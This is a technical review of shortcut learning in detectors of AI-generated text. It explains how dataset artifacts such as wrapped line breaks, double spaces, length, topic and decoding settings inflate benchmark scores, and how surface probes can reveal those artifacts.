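# Shortcut learning in detectors of AI-generated text

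## What is a shortcut, and how do detectors of machine-written text work?

A detector of AI-generated text is a program that estimates whether a person or a large language model wrote a passage. The two classes are called human text and machine text, and the model that produced a machine text is its generator. Universities, publishers and social media companies want such programs. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) cites an analysis of 15 million biomedical abstracts, which estimated that language models had helped with 13.5% of the papers written in 2024.

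Detectors work from the text alone. The main alternative is watermarking, where the generator leaves a statistical signature in its output. Watermarking works only if whoever runs the generator cooperates, and *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) notes that editing or paraphrasing can weaken the signature.

Detectors often score above 95% on public test collections. Part of that success comes from cues that have little to do with who wrote the text, such as line breaks, length, topic, or the style produced by one prompt. These cues are called shortcuts, and a detector that depends on them can fail badly on text from other sources. How a detector comes to rely on a shortcut depends on what it computes, and there are three main designs.

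### Trained detectors

A trained detector learns from example texts labeled human or machine. Developers usually start with an encoder, a neural network that turns a passage into a list of numbers and has already been trained at length on ordinary text. RoBERTa, from Facebook, and DeBERTa, from Microsoft, are the common choices. The developer splits each passage into tokens (words or pieces of words), runs them through the encoder, and adds a final layer that turns the resulting numbers into one score between 0 and 1. During fine-tuning, an algorithm compares each score with the correct label and slightly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error, over thousands of examples. A threshold, often 0.5, converts the score into a verdict.

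Nobody tells the network which properties of the text to use. Whatever lowers the error on the training texts will do.

In 2019 OpenAI fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise the output of its own GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports about 95% accuracy on text from the largest version. OpenAI also tried a much simpler detector, a logistic regression (a weighted sum of features, converted to a probability) over the words and word pairs in each text. Its accuracy ranged from 74% to 97%, depending on the size of GPT-2 and the method used to choose GPT-2's words.

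Other trained detectors use measurable features of the text instead of an encoder. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, describe each document by 38 features, including the number of paragraphs, the share of words that occur only once, the variation in sentence length, the number of grammatical mistakes, and how much the compression program gzip shrinks the text. An automatic procedure then discards the least useful features until 30 remain, and a standard classifier learns from those. Their best version came second on the leaderboard of PAN 2025, a public detection contest. A big advantage of this approach is that researchers can see which features produced a verdict.

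### Training-free detectors

Training-free detectors don't use labelled examples. They run the passage through an ordinary language model, compute a statistic from the model's probabilities, and compare it with a threshold. The idea is that machine text is more predictable to a language model than human text. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fast-DetectGPT* that a model leans towards statistically likely words because it learns from many people's writing and reproduces their collective habits, whereas an individual writes from a meaning and an intention.

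Detectors compute their basic statistics from the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), a model given the word "President" assigns a probability of 0.37 to "Joe", 0.24 to "Biden" and 0.11 to "Donald". The logarithm of the probability is −0.99 if the next word is "Joe" and −2.21 if it is "Donald". The log-likelihood detector averages these logarithms over the whole passage, and a high average suggests that a machine wrote it. The log-rank detector averages the logarithm of each word's rank among the model's predictions (first, second, third), and a low average suggests a machine. A third statistic, entropy, measures how widely the model's probabilities are spread, regardless of which word actually follows.

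Researchers call the setting white-box when the scoring model is also the generator. In a black-box setting, they use a different model to score the text, assuming that language models have much in common.

Raw predictability can mislead a detector that doesn't have the prompt. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) calls this the capybara problem. If someone asks a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the answer will contain very surprising combinations of words. They wouldn't surprise anyone who had seen the prompt, but a log-likelihood detector gets only the answer and will tend to label it human. So the better training-free methods compare the passage's predictability with a baseline for that same passage.

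Fast-DetectGPT builds its baseline from alternative words:

1. Run the passage through a language model once, which yields, at every position, a probability for each possible next token.
2. At every position, draw alternative tokens from those probabilities, keeping the text before that position fixed. The default is 10,000 samples.
3. Compute the log-probability of the real passage and the average log-probability, μ, of the samples.
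4. Subtract, and divide by the samples' standard deviation, σ.

The score is therefore (log p(x) − μ) / σ, where p(x) is the probability of the passage x. It measures how much more or less probable the real words are than those the model would typically produce in the same places. In the tests by Bao and colleagues, machine texts scored around 3 and human texts around 0. An earlier method, DetectGPT, made about a hundred rewrites of every passage and scored each one separately. DetectGPT took 22 hours to complete one set of runs, while the new method took four minutes.

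Binoculars gets its baseline from a second language model. The numerator of its score is the passage's log-perplexity, the average log-likelihood with the sign flipped, so a high value means surprising text. The denominator, the cross-perplexity, measures how surprising one model's predictions are when scored by the other, averaged over the positions in the passage. Dividing the first by the second corrects for odd subjects, such as a capybara in an observatory, because they raise both numbers. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the passage. Hans and colleagues tested GPT-4's capybara paragraph and found that, although it was more surprising than the average human text, its ratio was 0.73, well under their threshold of 0.901.

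Both methods are still standard points of comparison. *SPADE* (2026) runs each of them on three pairs of scoring models, from the older Falcon-7B to Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. Calling the methods "training-free" is a slight overstatement, because someone still has to choose the scoring models and use labelled texts to set a threshold.

### Asking a language model

The third and simplest design is to paste the passage into a prompt and ask a general-purpose chatbot whether a human or an AI wrote it. If the model's probabilities are available, the probability of the answer "AI" relative to "human" can serve as a score; otherwise the chatbot gives only a label. Zhou and Zhan point out that such judges are easy to deploy but may repeat the stylistic rules of thumb and biases that affect human raters and trained classifiers. Nobody has trained the chatbot on a detection dataset, so it cannot have learned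 a dataset's quirks that way, but it has presumably learned from many opinions about what AI writing looks like.

### How to score a detector

There are several ways to score a detector, and they can give very different impressions of the same program. Pudasaini and colleagues publish the full counts for one of their classifiers, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), on 10,000 texts from a contest called COLING 2025:

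| | Labelled machine | Labelled human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine texts | 6,141 | 139 | 6,280 |
| Human texts | 2,753 | 967 | 3,720 |

The detector wrongly labels 139 of 6,280 machine texts as human, a false negative rate of about 2%. It wrongly labels 2,753 of 3,720 human texts as machine text, a false positive rate of 74%. Its accuracy, the share of all texts it labels correctly, is 71%.

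The F1 score is calculated separately for each class. It combines precision (the share of texts given a label that actually belong to that class) with recall (the share of texts in the class that were given the label). F1 for the machine class is 0.81, only slightly higher than the 0.77 that a program would get on these texts by always answering "machine". F1 for the human class is 0.40. Macro-F1, the average of the two, is about 0.6 and is a fairer measure.

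On a test with equal numbers of human and machine texts, a detector that gives every text the same label gets an F1 of 0.667 for that class and 0 for the other, so its macro-F1 is 0.333. A score of exactly 0.333 on such a test usually means that the detector no longer distinguishes human texts from machine texts.

AUROC, or AUC, measures a detector's performance without setting a threshold. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, explain it as the chance that a random machine text gets a higher score than a random human text. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. When the model that generated the text also scored it, Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.99 on text from five older models, and plain log-likelihood averaged 0.87. Values below 0.5 are also possible. A detector with an AUROC of 0.1 separates the two kinds of text rather well, but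 it tends to give human texts the higher scores.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, so a detector can score well and still be unfit for use. Hans and colleagues argue that false positives cause the most harm, so they report how much machine text a detector catches when it wrongly flags only one in 10,000 human texts. This strict limit is reasonable because even a 1% false positive rate would produce 10,000 false accusations from a million honest essays. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, puts its own rate for whole documents below 1%.

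All of these numbers depend on where the test texts come from. An in-domain test uses texts from the same source as the training data, and an out-of-domain test uses texts from a different one. A gap between the two results is often the first sign of a shortcut.

### What a shortcut is

The term "shortcut" comes from general research on neural networks. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real use. In their toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons are always at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the shapes appear in different positions,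 it does no better than guessing, because it learned the positions and ignored the shapes.

A shortcut differs from overfitting. An overfitted rule works on the training examples but fails on new ones from the same source, so an ordinary held-out test exposes it. A shortcut passes that test because the new examples contain the same cue. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than others.

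Here, "shortcut" means a cue that predicts the label in a text detector's training or test data but not in the settings where people want to use the detector.

Suppose a collection contains 1,000 human texts and 1,000 machine texts, and 95% of the human texts have a line break in the middle of a sentence, compared with 5% of the machine texts. A detector that labels texts with such a break as human and all others as machine gets 950 texts in each class right, so its accuracy is 95%. Its accuracy on a held-out test from the same collection is also 95%. If a share *a* of human texts and a share *b* of machine texts carry the cue, and the two classes are the same size, the accuracy is (*a* + 1 − *b*) / 2. On a website where both classes carry the cue equally often, *a* equals *b* and the accuracy is 50%. If the website strips out all line breaks, the detector labels every text as machine-written,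 and its false positive rate is 100%. On a collection where the pattern is reversed, with the cue in 5% of human texts and 95% of machine texts, accuracy falls to 5%.

A detector can rely on a shortcut even when it has access to better evidence. Suppose the same texts also carry a genuine sign of authorship that is right 80% of the time, independently of the line breaks. A classifier that weighs the evidence correctly for its training data weights each cue by the logarithm of its odds, which is about 2.9 for the line break (ln(0.95/0.05)) and about 1.4 for the genuine sign (ln(0.80/0.20)). Because the line break has the larger weight, it determines the verdict whenever the two cues disagree. Every verdict is therefore the same as before, and accuracy on the website is still 50%, although the genuine sign alone would give 80%.

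Something similar happens in real text classifiers. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) took short texts with four emotion labels and added the word "honestly" to all of the excited texts, some of those with the two labels in between, and none of the neutral ones. They then fine-tuned the encoder BERT on these texts. It labeled 91% of test texts correctly when they had the same pattern, and 20% when the pattern was reversed.

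Larger datasets don't solve the problem by themselves, because more texts from the same pipeline contain the same cue. A line break is a very simple predictor, and according to Geirhos and colleagues, the standard training objective encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

### Three kinds of cue

Some cues are collection artifacts, differences that come from how the texts were gathered or processed. Voznyuk and Grabovoy found that in some benchmarks of scientific abstracts, the human texts keep the line breaks of their source files while the machine texts have none. Processing both classes in the same way removes a difference like this.

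Other cues are real features of the generated text but are specific to one model or prompt. They may not appear in text from another model, or from the same model with other instructions. In OpenAI's work on GPT-2, Solaiman and colleagues trained a detector on text that the largest GPT-2 had produced under a common setting, which restricts the model to the 40 most likely words at each step. The detector was about 99% accurate on more text of that kind, but only about 50% accurate, no better than chance, on text the same model produced without the restriction.

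Some shortcuts are real stylistic differences that hold only in some settings. In two other collections of abstracts, Voznyuk and Grabovoy found no useful formatting differences, but human and machine text were still easy to separate, largely because their average word length differed. Cleaning up the files cannot remove that difference, but it may not appear in school essays or blog posts. Gao and colleagues found that some style differences reverse when models imitate particular authors.

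These groups overlap. A low paragraph count could come from a script that deletes blank lines, a prompt for a short answer, or a lasting tendency of language models. Pudasaini and colleagues, whose COLING classifier depended heavily on paragraph count, treat it as a formatting artifact.

Researchers agree that a detector should not depend on collection artifacts, but they disagree about whether it may rely on real differences in style that hold only in some settings. Voznyuk and Grabovoy count these differences as legitimate signal because they lie in the writing itself, though they concede that such features can invert and mislead a detector. Pudasaini and colleagues are stricter. They treat a detector as an instrument meant to measure machine authorship, and they accept it as valid only if its evidence stays stable when the subject matter and the generator change, which rules out a cue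 that works on abstracts but fails on essays.

Part of the disagreement is over the word "spurious". *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) finds that researchers use it in several senses, including that a cue is irrelevant to the task or that it fails to generalise beyond the training data. Word length in abstracts can be relevant to the task but fail to generalise. The paper also points out that no correlation holds in every possible dataset, so requiring complete stability would make every cue spurious. In practice, researchers want cues that generalise in particular ways.

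That seems right, and it favours the permissive view in narrow settings. A journal that screens only abstracts, and regularly checks its detector on abstracts from current models, loses little by using word length as a cue. The stricter view is stronger when the verdict affects a person. A teacher with one essay and one score rarely knows which model or prompt the student might have used, so the teacher cannot tell whether the cue behind the score is still reliable.

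## How do misleading cues get into the texts that detectors learn from?

Researchers build most detection datasets the same way. They collect human texts, prompt a generator with the title or opening of each, clean the output, and label everything. A misleading cue can enter at any of these steps.

*TEXTMACHINA* (Sarvazyan, González and Franco-Salvador, 2024) presents a software tool that automates the creation of datasets for training detectors. It lists seven kinds of shortcut that this process can produce, which it calls biases: length, topic, structure, disclosure, encoding, language and context.

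One pair of product reviews shows six of the seven. The human review is a few short sentences about a microwave that "does microwave things in a small place". The machine text is much longer. It opens by apologizing for being an AI language model, praises a hotel where the narrator spent a wedding weekend, contains a garbled character, switches to Spanish and ends in a numbered list. A detector could use any of these differences to classify the pair correctly, but none would help it with an ordinary hotel review.

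### Collecting the human texts

Dataset builders usually take human-written texts from whatever sources they can download in bulk. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) took up to 2,000 human-written documents from each of eight sources for *RAID*, a collection of more than six million texts. The sources include BBC news, film reviews, recipes, poems and Reddit posts.

The choice of human texts can make detection look easier than it is. GLTR, a detector from 2019, counts how many words of a text fall among a language model's top guesses, and its developers reported an AUC of 0.87. Ippolito, Duckworth and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, trained a classifier on the same counts and got between 0.52 and 0.56, barely better than guessing. They think the gap arose because GLTR's human texts came from children's books, scientific abstracts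 and newspapers, while theirs came from the same kind of web pages that the generator, GPT-2, had learned from. If they are right, a good part of GLTR's score came from differences in the type of text rather than in whether a human or a model wrote it.

Converting web pages to plain text also introduces misleading cues. When trained students in a study by Ippolito and colleagues mistook human text for machine text, the excerpt often contained errors left by a script that had removed the web page's code. A detector would learn to treat these errors as a sign of human writing, because only the human texts in its training data contain them.

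A misleading cue can spread from one dataset to the next. The line breaks that Voznyuk and Grabovoy found in human abstracts come from source files that wrap lines at about 80 characters. These abstracts were included in a collection called M4. The organisers of a 2024 contest, SemEval, built on M4, and the organisers of COLING 2025 built on SemEval's data, so the way the abstracts were scraped affected all three benchmarks.

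Some documents have such a rigid layout that a generator may fail to reproduce it, and a detector can then identify the human texts by layout alone. Sarvazyan and colleagues give European Union legislation as an example of this structure bias.

The age of the human texts matters as well. *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?* (Gritsai, Voznyuk and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers can be confident a text is human if it is about five years old, but not if it is recent. But if the human texts are older than the machine texts, a detector could in principle learn to tell old from new. RAID's news articles come from a dataset published in 2006 and its film reviews from one published in 2011, while its machine texts all date from November 2023. For RAID's scientific abstracts, Dugan and colleagues used only papers from 2023 or later, so that the generators could not have memorised them. ChatGPT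 was already out by then, so some of those "human" abstracts may be partly machine text.

### Writing the prompts

The prompt has to tie each machine text to a human one. Some datasets use the human text's title or summary as the prompt, some use its first few words, and others use all of it with an instruction to paraphrase. For news, RAID prompts the model to write the body of a BBC article with a given title, without repeating the title.

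Machine texts that are too loosely tied to the human texts create topic bias. Sarvazyan and colleagues describe a set of reviews in which the human texts are all about hotels and the machine texts are about cars, books or electronics. If the prompts are too uniform, the detector may learn the style that one instruction produces.

Context bias can arise when a model generates text by continuing a human-written opening. Suppose a human text reads "I have two coins of €1, so I have €2". A model given everything up to the last word returns only "€2". If the dataset keeps the full sentence for the human but only the continuation for the machine, every machine text starts mid-sentence. The dataset should include the opening in both texts or in neither.

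Giving the generator no opening at all can be worse. Ippolito and colleagues generated text with GPT-2 under top-k sampling, choosing each token from the 40 most likely, the same limit OpenAI had used. Without an opening, the first token of every machine text was one of the same 40. A detector given only two tokens was about 90% accurate. When the researchers started each machine text with a single human-written word, accuracy fell to about 65%.

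Text length also depends partly on the prompt. For RAID, Dugan and colleagues deliberately did not ask for a particular length, because they wanted their prompts to match real use. The human texts in RAID average 379 tokens, GPT-3's average 186 and Llama 2's average 404, so a detector that treated short texts as machine-written would work for GPT-3 and fail for Llama 2. In HC3, a collection of answers by people and by ChatGPT, ChatGPT's median answer was 2.4 times as long as the human one, according to figures from Gritsai and colleagues. Voznyuk and Grabovoy, however, found length to be a strong cue in only two of the ten scientific subsets they examined.

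### What the generator adds

Disclosure bias, the easiest to spot, occurs when the generator writes "As an AI..." or leaves in a technical marker for the start or end of a text. Encoding bias occurs when the generator produces symbols in a different encoding from the human texts, most commonly with multilingual models and emoji. Language bias occurs when it answers in the wrong language.

Careful prompting reduces the more obvious flaws in generated text, such as endless repetition and comments about the task. In each of two rounds, Dugan and colleagues read ten outputs per model for every kind of text and rewrote the prompts that caused problems, but they could not eliminate these flaws entirely.

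Decoding settings, the rules for picking each token from the model's probabilities, leave a cue that readers can't see. Ippolito and colleagues compared unrestricted sampling, top-k sampling, and nucleus sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens up to a combined probability of 96%. They used up to 250,000 machine texts for each setting. Top-k sampling overuses common words. The first token the model generated was one of the same 500 in 80% of top-k texts, while it took at least 1,100 tokens to cover the same share of human texts or texts from the other two settings. A classifier that only counted words was 79% accurate on top-k text and about 60% accurate on text from the other two settings.

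The opposite was true for people. The trained students were right 64% of the time on top-k text and 77% on nucleus text, presumably because a model confined to likely words makes fewer odd mistakes.

Detectors trained on text from one sampling method often failed on text from another. The encoder BERT, fine-tuned on top-k text, scored 90% on other top-k text but 44% on unrestricted text, which is worse than chance. When fine-tuned on nucleus text, it scored between 78% and 81% on top-k, nucleus and unrestricted text. This is old work on a weak model, but it explains why OpenAI's GPT-2 detector failed in the same way.

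The problem persisted after GPT-2, and it also affects detectors that need no training. Some open models come with a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of words the model has already used. Dugan and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of human texts. At that threshold, Binoculars, a training-free detector, caught 72% of randomly sampled text from three open models that had no chat training. With the penalty switched on, it caught 0.6%. None of the twelve earlier collections that Dugan and colleagues compared with RAID varied the decoding setting, and some did not record it.

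### Cleaning and labelling

Cleaning introduces a misleading cue whenever it treats human-written and AI-generated texts differently, for example when a script tidies the spacing in only one of the two classes. The TextMachina tool therefore applies its main cleaning steps to both.

Some formatting differences remained in RAID even though it was carefully built. Voznyuk and Grabovoy report that Dugan and colleagues named two of them, numbered lists in the generated recipes and line breaks at regular intervals, and judged that they had little effect on detection.

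RAID's results suggest that this is true of most detectors but not all. In one test, Dugan and colleagues inserted blank lines at half of the sentence boundaries in the machine texts. Eleven of the twelve detectors lost less than eight percentage points or improved. The twelfth, a RoBERTa model trained on HC3, went from catching 45% of machine texts to 5%. The test adds new breaks, so it does not measure the effect of the ones already in RAID, but it does show that an average over detectors can hide one that depends almost entirely on layout.

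The labels can also mislead a detector if one class is much more common than the other. RAID has 34 unaltered machine texts for every human text, because each human document has a counterpart from every model and setting. A program that labelled every text as machine-written would be 97% accurate on these texts, so anyone who trains on them has to rebalance them first.

### What pairing removes, and what it leaves

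The standard defence is to pair every human text with a machine text on the same subject, which removes some cues. If each BBC headline has one human and one machine article, sport and politics each make up the same share of both classes, so treating sport as a sign of human writing doesn't help the detector.

Human and machine texts with the same title can still be about different things. Dugan and colleagues print all eleven models' versions of a Reddit post titled "VW album track list/lyric sheet inquiry?". The original poster was asking about a record by the band Vampire Weekend. Only one model named that band, while two wrote about an album called "Volkswagen", two about the Velvet Underground, and one about a band called Volcano Witch. The human post has spelling mistakes and a theory about why some words on the sheet are circled. Five of the eleven machine posts contain the phrase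 "Thanks in advance". The human and machine posts share a title and genre but differ in content, tone, spelling and stock phrases.

Some of those differences are what a detector should find. Others are specific to one model or prompt, and pairing doesn't separate the two kinds. CHEAT and GPABench2, the two collections of abstracts in which Voznyuk and Grabovoy found no useful formatting cues, are paired in this way, and a simple classifier based on word frequencies still scored 0.99 or higher on them.

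Near-perfect scores on paired data are therefore hard to interpret. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, by Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, describes a contest on RAID in which several teams passed 99% accuracy while wrongly flagging 5% of human texts. The best off-the-shelf detector in the original RAID tests had reached 85%. But the contestants' detectors had been trained on every kind of text and every generator in RAID. They may have learned general features of machine text, or patterns specific to the eleven models and artifacts of RAID's own pipeline.

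### A review of 18 datasets

Gritsai and colleagues tried to measure the quality of finished datasets directly. They took 18 from contests and research papers, fine-tuned a multilingual version of DeBERTa on each, and, where the texts were in English, also ran two training-free detectors. Some of the F1 scores:

| Dataset | Fine-tuned DeBERTa | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 | 0.998 | 0.931 | 0.972 |
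| M4 | 0.987 | 0.871 | 0.881 |
| GPT-2 outputs | 0.972 | 0.495 | 0.412 |
| DAGPap22 | 0.968 | 0.333 | 0.562 |
| MGTBench | 0.961 | 0.364 | 0.447 |

Every detector does well on HC3. In the last three rows, only the detector trained on the dataset does well, as one would expect if it had learned cues peculiar to that dataset. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because fine-tuning also teaches a detector real differences between human and AI text, and Gritsai and colleagues ran the training-free methods with small scoring models, which may have lowered their scores. If their F1 is an average over both classes, the 0.333 on DAGPap22 is what a detector would score by always giving the same answer, so a badly placed threshold could explain it.

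They also altered the texts, replacing words with synonyms or reordering sentences, and measured how far an encoder's numerical representation of each text moved. They argue that in a good dataset, the representations of human and machine texts should move by similar amounts. They concluded that every dataset failed at least one of their checks and that none allows a reliable estimate of how good a detector is.

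These checks don't establish that conclusion, though it may well be right. The paper sets no threshold for passing them. The Russian dataset RuATD had the worst result on both alterations, but it was also the hardest dataset for the fine-tuned detector, with a score of 0.765. So a bad result doesn't mean that a dataset is easy to solve, and it doesn't identify the cue.

### Favourite words, and how they drift

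Even a clean dataset goes out of date, because the words that generators overuse change. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, counted words in 14 million biomedical abstracts. They projected each word's 2021–2022 trend forward to 2024 and compared the result with the word's actual frequency. "Delves" was 28 times as common as expected, "underscores" 11 times and "showcasing" 10 times. In all, 319 style words, mostly verbs, were unusually frequent. The pandemic had also changed scientific vocabulary, but almost entirely through subject-matter words such as "remdesivir".

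Kobak and colleagues inferred from these counts that at least 10% of abstracts in the first half of 2024 had been processed with a language model. The 13.5% that Voznyuk and Grabovoy cite comes from a later version of the analysis. Both figures are minimums because a chatbot can edit an abstract without adding any of the listed words.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, get closer to the true share. Let β be the share of papers written with a model's help, and let q be the share of all papers that contain a given word. If the word appears in a share p_human of unassisted papers and p_LLM of assisted ones, then

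q = (1 − β) p_human + β p_LLM, so β = (q − p_human) / (p_LLM − p_human).

Nobody can observe p_LLM, but it can't exceed 1, so β is at least (q − p_human) / (1 − p_human). In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%. That gives at least 0.17/0.67, or 25%. Holzwarth and colleagues then pool many words, so that nearly every assisted paper contains at least one of them. This brings p_LLM close to 1 and the minimum close to the real value. Their estimates for 1.2 million biomedical papers are:

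| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

"Assisted" here includes light editing. The estimates also assume that unassisted writing would have continued along its old trend, which becomes less certain every year. Holzwarth and colleagues cite evidence that people have begun to copy chatbots' vocabulary, even in speech, and that writers now avoid words known as signs of AI writing. They don't know which effect is stronger, but either one changes how reliably a detector can use a word like "delves" to identify AI-generated text.

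The baseline for human text has also become more uniform across countries. Before 2023, these marker words were much rarer in papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers. By 2025, they were almost equally common everywhere.

The generators also change. Two earlier studies prompted chatbots, counted the words they favoured, and used the counts to estimate what share of computer science abstracts had been written with a model's help. For the same abstracts, one study estimated 35% and the other 18%. Holzwarth and colleagues attribute the gap to the choice of prompts and models. A list of favoured words therefore describes particular models under particular prompts, and those models may be withdrawn. OpenAI, for example, had withdrawn its GPT-3 model by January 2024, two months after Dugan and colleagues used it for RAID.

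Punctuation probably changes over time too, but year-by-year counts are scarcer. Voznyuk and Grabovoy include the rates of em dashes and curly quotation marks among their formatting cues. These marks are ambiguous evidence because a generator, a word processor or a website's typesetting can produce them.

Both older and recent human texts cause problems in a new dataset. Those from before late 2022 have reliable labels but outdated vocabulary, so a detector can learn to recognize when a text was written instead of whether a machine wrote it. Texts from 2026 have current vocabulary, but in fields like biomedicine most of them may be partly machine-written. Commissioning new writing under supervision would avoid both problems but cost far more than scraping.

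## How can one test whether a benchmark contains a shortcut and whether a detector uses it?

The data and the detector need separate tests, because a misleading cue in a dataset does no harm if detectors ignore it, and a detector can depend on a cue that the dataset lacks. Voznyuk and Grabovoy built a test for each and tried both on scientific writing.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy used ten collections of English text, each a subset of a larger benchmark. M4, SemEval-2024 and COLING 2025 each supply two, one of abstracts from the preprint server arXiv and one of peer reviews from the PeerRead collection. The other four are paper introductions from IDMGSP, computer science abstracts from CHEAT, and two sets of abstracts from GPABench2, one in computer science and one in physics. In all ten, the generator wrote each machine text from scratch, usually given a title. They left out machine rewrites of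 human texts because a rewrite keeps some of the original author's writing.

### Testing the data: the surface probe

A surface probe is a simple classifier that sees features such as length and punctuation but no words. If it can separate the two classes, then so can a detector that has learned nothing about how people or machines write. Voznyuk and Grabovoy used a logistic regression with 27 features:

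- Size: the number of characters, words and sentences, and the average sentence length.
- Word shape: the average word length and how much it varies, the share of distinct words, and the share of words that occur only once.
- Punctuation: how often each of ten kinds of mark appears.
- Formatting: how often line breaks, runs of whitespace, curly quotation marks and long dashes appear.
- Other marks: how often digits, capitals, numbers, unusual characters and commands from the typesetting system LaTeX appear.

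They ran the probe on up to 10,000 texts per class and scored it only on texts it was not trained on. They then ran it again after normalizing the formatting, which replaces every run of spaces and line breaks with one space, and curly quotation marks and long dashes with their plain keyboard versions. In the results below, all scores are macro-F1 except for the classifier that uses only the four formatting features, which is scored by AUC. The last column gives the scores of a classifier that uses only words and word pairs.

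| Subset | Surface probe | Probe after normalizing | Formatting only (AUC) | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2024 arXiv | 0.997 | 0.729 | 0.997 | 0.880 |
| M4 arXiv | 0.995 | 0.746 | 0.996 | 0.917 |
| COLING 2025 arXiv | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.943 | 0.916 |
| M4 reviews | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.822 | 0.998 |
| SemEval-2024 reviews | 0.941 | 0.914 | 0.709 | 0.947 |
| COLING 2025 reviews | 0.854 | 0.839 | 0.708 | 0.967 |
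| IDMGSP introductions | 0.907 | 0.888 | 0.785 | 0.961 |
| GPABench2 computer science | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.547 | 0.999 |
| GPABench2 physics | 0.935 | 0.934 | 0.524 | 0.999 |
| CHEAT | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.519 | 0.992 |

On the three arXiv subsets, the probe is nearly perfect, and normalizing the formatting lowers its score by 0.20 to 0.27. On GPABench2 and CHEAT, formatting is almost useless to the probe and normalizing it changes almost nothing, but the probe still scores between 0.83 and 0.94, mostly because of the difference in average word length. A high probe score is therefore not proof of a collection artifact, and a drop in the score after normalizing is better evidence of one.

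A small drop in AUC after normalizing the formatting doesn't prove that the benchmark has no formatting shortcut. On the M4 reviews, the four formatting features alone reach an AUC of 0.822, yet normalizing the formatting lowers the full probe's AUC by only 0.005, presumably because the other 23 features compensate for the missing four. A detector could still rely on formatting in those reviews, so the formatting-only score is the safer check for a shortcut.

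Voznyuk and Grabovoy also compare the probe with the winners of the two contests, who reached 0.975 accuracy at SemEval-2024 and 0.831 macro-F1 at COLING 2025. This comparison favors the probe because the contests mixed several kinds of text, while the probe was tested on one kind at a time, always from the same source as its training data.

Duplicates could have inflated the scores too. M4 stores each of its roughly 3,000 human arXiv abstracts five times, once per generator, so a random split puts copies of the same abstract in both training and test data. Voznyuk and Grabovoy retrained two encoders with all copies kept on one side of the split. Average scores fell by about 0.005, so duplication had inflated them very little.

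### Where the line breaks and double spaces come from

The human arXiv abstracts are wrapped, with a median line length of 76 characters. The machine abstracts came straight from the generators and have a median line length of about 480 characters.

Double spaces distinguish human from machine abstracts far better than line breaks do. Every human abstract in the M4 and SemEval-2024 subsets contains a double space, compared with 2.2% of machine abstracts in M4 and 2.0% in SemEval-2024. Line breaks are less useful because 53% of the machine abstracts in M4 and 66% of those in SemEval-2024 also contain at least one. A program that labels a SemEval-2024 abstract human whenever it finds a double space classifies all of the human abstracts and 98% of the machine abstracts correctly, which is 99% accuracy if the classes are equal in size.

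The line breaks and double spaces in the human abstracts more likely come from arXiv's own layout than from text extraction from PDF files, the cause given in the abstract of Voznyuk and Grabovoy's paper. Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2023) took the human abstracts for *M4* from a ready-made arXiv collection on the data-sharing site Kaggle, which doesn't fit the PDF explanation. According to arXiv's help page, as quoted in a code comment in the citation tool Manubot, the site wraps abstracts to 80 characters for email and keeps an author's line break only if spaces follow it. Such indented lines would probably account for the double spaces as well. There is no reason to expect these line breaks or double spaces in a chatbot's output.

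Wang and colleagues warned that repeated line breaks and bullet points in machine text could give detectors a shortcut, but the human text contained more revealing marks. They checked quality by reading 10 to 20 samples for each generator and kind of text and judging whether they were plausible, which could easily miss a double space. They also asked four people with a background in language technology to tell human abstracts from ChatGPT's, and the four were right 72% of the time.

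The problem is smaller in later data but still present. In COLING 2025, the double spaces are about equally rare in both classes, appearing in 4% of human and 7% of machine abstracts. Line breaks still appear in 91% of the human abstracts and 26% of the machine ones, so a rule that checks only for line breaks is 82% accurate.

Other collections have similar cues, though few are as strong. Those in RAID seem to have little effect on most detectors. In *MELD*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) built a large training set from arXiv papers and found that the human passages often kept the line breaks of their source files, while the machine rewrites usually didn't. Line wrapping alone separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.74.

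HC3, the collection of answers by people and ChatGPT, has a cue that is even harder to see. Its human answers have a stray space before punctuation marks. *Multiscale Positive-Unlabeled Detection of AI-Generated Texts* (2023) tests a rule that labels a sentence as human if it contains a space followed by a full stop. On single sentences, this rule gets an F1 of 82.12%, compared with 81.89% for the RoBERTa detector that HC3's creators had fine-tuned.

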